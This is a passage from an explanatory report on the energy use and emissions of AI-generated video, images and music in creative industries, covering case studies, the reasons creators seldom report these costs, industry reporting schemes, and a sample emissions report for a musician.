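A November 2026 study describes what may be a more ordinary production. The French agency fifty-five conducted the study for The Brandtech Group, a marketing company. Fruggr, a consultancy on responsible computing, reviewed it. Le Fil IA's *Comment réduire l'empreinte carbone des vidéos générées par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that a 30-second advertisement made for a client in 2025 took 500 generated texts, 4,000 images and 926 videos. The team used the texts to help prepare prompts and the images to settle the look of each shot before animating it. Generating the texts,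 images and videos emitted about 120 kg of CO2e in total, excluding any conventional filming.

Video made up 17% of the outputs but 93% of the emissions, at about 120 grams per clip against roughly 2 grams per text or image. The figure per clip is a little above Carbon Trust's range, but the two studies aren't independent. Besides measuring two open models, Stable Video Diffusion and a CogVideo model, fifty-five relied on earlier research from Hugging Face, where Delavande and colleagues work. A calculator then extrapolated to other models by resolution, length, frame rate, steps and country. For a closed model, it used data from open models with a similar design, so the 120 kg is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

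The study puts emissions from a two-second clip at about 12 grams on American servers and 1 gram on French ones. That twelvefold difference would be about sixfold using Carbon Trust's grid figures. Server location matters a great deal, but users of closed models can seldom choose it.

In June 2026, Publicis, AXA, Engie and La Poste founded an alliance to build a common open-source tool for estimating the impact of AI-made marketing, and five more French groups joined, including L'Oréal and Renault, according to Clubic's *L'Oréal, Renault, Orange... Les géants français s'unissent contre la face cachée* (2026).

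### Discarded attempts

The three productions used very different numbers of clips for each second on screen:

| Production | Clips | Finished length | Clips per finished second | Emissions per finished second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second advertisement | 926 | 30 s | 31 | 4 kg |
| Visual effects scene | 2,137 | 53 s | 40 | 17–40 kg |
| Coca-Cola | 70,000 | 60 s, in several versions | 1,167 | 43–450 kg |

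The emissions aren't strictly comparable, since the visual effects figure includes the artists' computers and the others don't. But in each case nearly everything the team generated was a draft. The visual effects studio enlarged only 87 of its 2,137 clips, about three per shot, which implies a scene of about 29 shots. If one clip per shot reached the screen, the studio made about 74 clips for each one it used.

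A figure for a single clip is therefore a poor guide to a finished work. Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions* compares one clip with a cup of coffee from a pod. Multiplying the scene's 29 shots by 50 to 100 grams each would give 1.5 to 2.9 kg, which is at least 300 times too low.

Choosing between versions is part of making a film, so not all of these drafts are waste. 3D rendering also produces discarded versions, each of which takes far more computer time. Some contracts require a minimum number of rounds so that producers and studios can give feedback. Still, fifty-five's team estimates that it could have cut its advertisement's emissions from 120 kg to 40 kg, mainly by generating less. It hasn't repeated the job to test this estimate. Amateurs, who typically make fewer than 50 clips for a video, may emit up to 30 times less than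 a professional team.

An easy way to reduce emissions is to make decisions with still images before generating video. At fifty-five's rates, a team could generate about 60 images for the emissions of one clip. It can also keep the resolution low until the end, as the visual effects studio did. By Wan's formulas, generating an eight-second clip directly at 2160p would take around 37 kWh, about 75 times as much electricity as at 720p. Carbon Trust estimates that enlarging a finished clip takes 0.2 to 1.5 kWh. That estimate is very rough because it was derived from list prices, but enlarging would still take less electricity even if the estimate were much too low.

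Price may limit the number of attempts users make more than concern about emissions does. Carbon Trust takes OpenAI's decision to close Sora in 2026 as a hint that the company no longer wanted to subsidise the service's energy use. It expects casual use to fall if other services start charging the full cost of their clips.

The number of attempts is the largest multiplier in the footprint and the only input that users can record without the provider's help. Even full disclosure by the developer would not supply it. Carbon Trust recommends that studios log how many clips they generate with each model, at which resolution, for every finished scene. A studio with that log could recalculate its footprint whenever a better figure for the energy per clip appears.

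## Why people who create with AI rarely report its costs

Most people who make songs, pictures or clips with AI never receive an energy figure, and few clients, festivals or funders ask them for one. The missing figure is the most obvious reason they don't report energy use, but it can't be the only one, because many researchers who trained music models themselves knew the hardware and running time and still left them out of their papers.

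### Where the figure gets lost

When an artist types a prompt into Leonardo, a service that sells access to Google's Veo, Leonardo forwards the prompt to Google, a data centre generates the clip, and Leonardo deducts credits from the artist's account. Meters in the data centre measure the electricity, but each machine may serve many people, so someone has to divide the reading among their requests. Google has done this for text prompts to its chatbot. Without a similar figure from Google for video, Leonardo knows only how many clips it bought and what they cost. If a developer rents its data centre, the operator has the meter readings and the developer has the request counts, so neither can calculate the energy per request alone.

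The visual effects studio in Carbon Trust's case study generated 1,450 clips on its own workstations and measured their energy use at 794 kWh, or about 0.55 kWh per clip. For the other 687 clips, which came from cloud services, it knew only how many credits it had spent. Carbon Trust converted these credits to seconds of video at 15 credits per second, a rate from one company's price list, and then applied an energy formula for a different model. If that company changed its prices, the same method would give a different energy figure for the same clips.

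Studios that run an open model on rented cloud computers can get emissions reports, unlike people who subscribe to a website. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide these reports on customers' cloud use, partly because customers asked for them. A studio may have to set up a separate project for its AI work to distinguish those emissions from the rest.

Creators also leave out details they could report without an energy figure from the developer, such as which model they used. Jääskeläinen, Pargman and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards sustainability assessment of artificial intelligence in artistic practices*, used online material to study the work of three well-known AI artists, Sougwen Chung, Refik Anadol and Mario Klingemann. The artists' portfolios gave no clear information on which models they had used, how much data the models were trained on or how long training took. The artists may still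 have kept records of these details, since a portfolio is publicity.

### Subscriptions and unlogged attempts

Film crews can estimate much of their footprint from invoices for fuel, flights and hotels. BAFTA Albert, the British screen industry's environmental organisation, now expects productions to check their footprints against their accounts, according to *Surviving the Switch* (2026), a guide to the organisation's new carbon toolkit by the consultancy Picture Zero. People who generate images on a flat monthly subscription can't estimate their footprint from the bill, because it is the same for ten images as for a thousand. Even a separate charge for electricity would be easy to overlook, since a thousand images at 1.2 watt-hours each use 1.2 kWh, which costs perhaps 20 cents.

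Discarded attempts are harder to trace than purchases. In most of the cases Jääskeläinen and colleagues studied, the artists hadn't documented their process, including how many iterations they made. They built small prototypes before the final piece, and one artist reworked pieces that had already been exhibited, possibly with the same code. This makes it unclear which work the energy used for earlier versions should be counted towards.

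Jääskeläinen and colleagues suggest assessing an artist's practice over a period of time instead of one work. This suits subscriptions, since a service can total a month's use more easily than an artist can sort it by project. But a client or gallery can't tell from a yearly total what one commission used.

People also forget smaller uses of AI. *The HCI GenAI CO2ST Calculator* (Inie, Falk and Selvan, 2025) presents an online calculator for researchers who study how people use computers. Researchers report their AI use separately for each phase of a project, partly so that they remember uses like automatic transcription, proofreading and pictures for a conference talk.

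Still, people can count their attempts. The team behind the 30-second advertisement in Le Fil IA's report and the visual effects studio both did, and many services keep a gallery of each user's past outputs. Poor logging is a good explanation for hobbyists, who have no reason to keep count, but a weaker one for companies that already track hours and expenses for their clients.

### Who asks for a figure

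ISMIR, a music research conference, had no rule on reporting computing resources when Holzapfel and colleagues studied its papers in 2024. They urged it to adopt a rule like the one at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, which required authors to state the type and amount of computing they had used. The NeurIPS guidelines for 2021 and 2022 also recommended using software to track emissions, but a later version dropped this advice. The loss was fairly small, because the details authors must report are enough to roughly estimate electricity use.

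Voluntary reporting can also penalise openness. Holzapfel and colleagues' energy ranking names the papers that gave full details, while authors who disclosed nothing escaped scrutiny. Requiring everyone to report would remove this disadvantage.

The British screen industry is good evidence that people report emissions when required to. April Sotomayor, BAFTA Albert's head of industry sustainability, writes that nearly all the major UK commissioning bodies make its carbon calculator mandatory. More than 2,500 film and television productions submitted data for 2024, with total emissions of nearly 175,000 tonnes, according to British Cinematographer's *BAFTA albert launches Accelerate 2025* (2025).

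AI is still mostly missing from this system. IBC's *AI’s carbon question*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the calculator covers traditional production fairly well but doesn't compare it with AI. The article adds that this may soon change. BAFTA Albert is replacing its toolkit, and the old one closes on 17 December, according to its *Current Toolkit Closure Guidance*.

Picture Zero's guide, written in June before the new toolkit's launch, lists 13 categories of emissions, including cloud computing and post-production services but none specifically for AI. A production that entered the emissions from its AI clips under cloud computing would combine them with those from file storage and everything else it runs online. The official spreadsheet also has no field for the source of a figure, which is a serious gap for AI video because estimates vary so widely.

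Sustainability schemes in advertising and film funding could also collect information about AI use. AdGreen, an Advertising Association scheme, has added cloud computing to its carbon calculator (Stone, in *AdGreen to address 'hidden' production emissions via updated calculator*). In June 2026 the British Film Institute published a sustainability handbook with BBC Film and Film4, and said it would pay for sustainability consultants on the features it funds. Those consultants could ask for a log of AI clips along with the fuel receipts.

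The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) goes further, requiring carbon data from everyone who enters its 2026 awards and whole-life data for the Stirling Prize. It can do this because the profession has a standard method, which RIBA names in its rules. An art prize that required emissions figures for AI works today would receive guesses based on different assumptions. It could instead require the name of the model and the number of outputs, which entrants can record without a standard method.

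### Work built on borrowed models

Many music researchers adapt a model that someone else trained. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that in such cases outsiders can estimate only the energy used for the added work. Their examples include a 2023 paper that used ChatGPT to help transcribe song lyrics. OpenAI has never published how much energy it took to train ChatGPT.

Some artists do count the original training. Marks and colleagues plan to make a very small image generator as an artwork by adapting a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They argue that the footprint must include the training of that version's parent model, which brings the total to roughly 15,000 kg of CO2e. Ten hours of fine-tuning on one 700-watt chip would add about 3 kg on the average American grid.

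If each artist who adapted the model assigned all 15 tonnes of its emissions to one artwork, they would count the same emissions thousands of times. An artist can instead name the parent model and give its published total on a separate line. For a closed model, the artist has to write on that line that the total is unknown.

Many reports would be incomplete because the models were trained by someone else, but that is a poor reason to report nothing. Whoever fine-tuned a model knows how long the fine-tuning took and what hardware it ran on.

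### Copyright and jobs

Arguments about copyright and lost work may also leave little attention for energy use. An illustrator whose pictures are in a training set or a composer who loses a commission has an obvious complaint, but nobody can trace their own losses to the emissions from generating one song.

Research only partly supports the idea that concern about copyright keeps people from discussing energy use. Julia Barnett's 2023 review of 884 papers on generative audio found that fewer than 10% discussed any negative impact. Those that did raised concerns including fraud, deepfakes and copyright. Holzapfel and colleagues cite the review as evidence that the field neglects ethics, including environmental harm. They also cite an estimate that fewer than 0.5% of ISMIR submissions from 2011 to 2020 discussed ethics. Since so few papers mention any harm, concern about copyright is unlikely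 to explain why researchers rarely discuss energy. Both counts predate the recent growth of commercial song generators, and neither covers working musicians, for whom the explanation is more plausible.

A project can address both consent and energy use. Marks and colleagues want to train their generator on images that people contribute willingly, credit the contributors, and run the training on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Training on a small collection gathered with permission also takes less computing than training on billions of pictures copied from the web.

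### Is one person's share too small to matter?

The argument that one person's share is negligible is strong for text and images. Generating a million images at 1.2 watt-hours each would emit about 490 kg of CO2e on the average American grid, slightly less than one person's return flight between Paris and Abu Dhabi, according to the travel figures for the Noor language models. An illustrator could therefore cut more emissions by taking fewer flights than by generating fewer images.

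Video can be a much larger item, but it may still be a small part of a whole production. The British productions that reported for 2024 averaged about 70 tonnes each, so the 0.9 to 2.1 tonnes for the AI visual effects scene would be 1 to 3% of that average.

Critics answer that small shares add up. Jääskeläinen (2023), in *Explainable Sustainability for AI in the Arts*, accepts that individual art projects may have little impact, but expects a much larger total if companies such as Netflix adopt generated content on a large scale. Emissions also add up within a single agency. The 30-second advertisement emitted about as much as making a laptop, and ten like it in a year would emit more than a tonne.

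The critics are right that a small share doesn't show how large the total is, since any total looks small when divided among enough people. But the total alone doesn't show that each person should spend much time on measurement. Jääskeläinen and colleagues themselves ask whether measuring could take more resources than it saves. A small footprint is a good reason to keep a report short but a weak reason to omit it, because readers can't know that the footprint is small until someone estimates it.

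There is also little direct evidence that this belief keeps people silent. When Paludan and colleagues interviewed 24 design students, those who ignored the environment gave other reasons. Some hadn't known that AI had an environmental impact, and others forgot about it, didn't care or thought it was the company's responsibility.

### Showing artists their energy use

Researchers have tested whether artists change their habits when they see the energy figures. Jääskeläinen describes two prototypes, including the Green Notebook, which resembles a paper workbook. Artists write down ideas in it and receive information about the energy needed for choices such as which chips to use or whether to train a model. It also includes reflective questions. The hardest part was working out the concrete impact of an abstract artistic idea. Artists also disagreed about whether the tone should be brief and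 factual or more like a polite conversation.

The other prototype added a display to a browser-based generator. The display turned from green to orange to red as the user chose settings that used more energy. According to Paludan and colleagues, most people who tried it wanted to redo their work with lower settings for early drafts. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would use less energy over several months.

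The design students were also unsure whether such feedback would change what they did. One thought it would make a difference to people in general but probably not to him, and another expected to find it stressful. Half were open to giving up some precision or speed to reduce their impact.

Several students wanted comparisons with familiar things, and one suggested telling users that a prompt could have charged their phone by 10%. For a phone with a 13-watt-hour battery, that is 1.3 watt-hours, close to the central estimate for one image. In the students' experiment, however, an image took about 0.3 watt-hours, or 2% of a charge. A comparison that is easy to understand can therefore be wrong by a factor of four if it uses a figure for another model.

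Jääskeläinen warns that a green light could mislead people into thinking their work is sustainable while total use worldwide keeps growing. A plain number with a running total would partly avoid this, because the total rises even when each image is efficient. Changing a tool's default settings may save energy more reliably than any display, since it also affects people who ignore the display.

### Who profits, and how much is made

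Some critics think energy figures are the wrong focus. Holzapfel and colleagues argue that researchers should also ask who causes the impact, who pays for the work and who benefits from it. Jääskeläinen also points to mining and low-paid labour, which a display of kilowatt-hours leaves out.

Marks and colleagues make the most radical case. They blame the rebound effect on companies' pursuit of profit. They want governments to charge technology companies for electricity according to its environmental impact, and they hope that media makers will give up image generation.

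This criticism applies most strongly to figures for a single output, which can fall while the total rises. Reporting the number of clips and the total would show the increase, so the problem is which figure people choose to report.

The best reply to the critics is that arguing about scale requires numbers, as the music research shows. Researchers with company ties co-wrote 35% of the 113 papers that Holzapfel and colleagues examined. Among the 26 papers with enough detail for an energy estimate, those with company co-authors accounted for about 89% of the estimated electricity use. Only four of the 80 papers on music generators mentioned corporate funding or chips from Nvidia. The energy estimates therefore helped show who causes the impact, a political question that the funding statements mostly left open.

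Pricing electricity at its environmental cost also requires a reliable figure. At an illustrative carbon price of $200 per tonne, Marks and colleagues' mistaken figure of 300 grams per image would add 6 cents to each one, enough to make a heavy user reconsider. Generating an image with 1.2 watt-hours from the average American grid emits about half a gram, which would add a hundredth of a cent. At that level, a carbon price alone would hardly affect how many images people make, so reducing the number would require another policy.

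### A report a creator could write today

Creators can already record almost everything except the energy per output, which they can give as a range. Inie and colleagues recommend noting the model, the number of uses, and the length or resolution of each output. For an interactive work, they also recommend counting test runs and the number of times the audience used it. Their table of energy per use mixes up watt-hours and kilowatt-hours, so their list of what to record is more useful than their energy figures. Carbon Trust advises stating which figures are measured and which are estimated, the method and main assumptions, and anything left out.

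Suppose a musician makes a three-minute song and a video for it with online services. The energy part of the report could look like this:

| Item | Generated | Used | Energy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 60 | 1 | 2–30 Wh | 0.1–1.8 kWh |
| Images, as starting points for clips | 400 | 36 | 0.3–2.8 Wh | 0.1–1.1 kWh |
| Clips | 300 | 36 | 100–1,000 Wh | 30–300 kWh |
| Musician's laptop, 80 hours at 75 watts | – | – | – | 6 kWh |
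| Total | | | | 36–309 kWh |

The rest of the report needs only a few lines:

- **Models:** the name and version of each model, and the website that sold access to it.
- **Settings:** clips of five seconds at 720p and 24 frames per second. The service doesn't show the number of denoising steps.
- **Location:** unknown. The emissions are 15 to 127 kg of CO2e on the average American grid, or 2 to 20 kg on the French one.
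- **Method:** the musician counted the outputs and laptop hours. The energy per output comes from tests of open models, which may differ from the ones used.
- **Missing:** training, the manufacture of chips and computers, the internet connection, and the storage and streaming of the finished video.

The range for clips comes from the two versions of Wan, the open video model. The low end is for the smaller version with its developers' speedups, and the high end is for the larger version without them. Both figures include cooling and are about twice the energy of Wan's standard clip, because 24 frames per second requires more frames. Clips make up more than 80% of the total even at the low end, so a musician with little time could count only the clips.

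One sentence in the video's credits is enough: "This video was made from 60 songs, 400 images and 300 clips generated with AI; estimated emissions were 15 to 127 kg of CO2e on the US grid, excluding training."
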